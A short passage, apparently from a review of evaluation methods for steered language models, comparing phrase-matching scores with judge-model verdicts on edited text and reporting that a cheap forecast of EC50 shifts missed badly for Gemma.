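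Scoring methods that take little compute can fail on edited text, which is what a strength sweep has to score. Gupta and Gupta scored answers by checking which of two phrases they contained, then compared a sample with the verdicts of a judge model. The two methods agreed on 76% to 78% of answers from trained models on one dataset, but on only 44% to 66% of answers from steered models, which often mentioned a phrase without committing to it. One of the researchers labelled 20 steered answers without seeing either score, and agreed with the judge on 19 and with the phrase check on 15. The sample was chosen to include many disputed answers, so it doesn't give a general error rate. It suggests that evaluators should check such a scoring method on edited text, because a check on ordinary text can make it look more reliable than it is.

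Forecasts take even less compute, since they need no generated text, but they have a poor record so far. Pinto built one that predicted the shift in EC50 from the model's response to small edits. It ranked the first five models in the correct order, but for Gemma it predicted that EC50 would rise by 56, and the measured EC50 fell by 886. A forecast like this might help an evaluator decide where to start a sweep, but the evaluator still has to run the sweep in the setting where people will use the edit.
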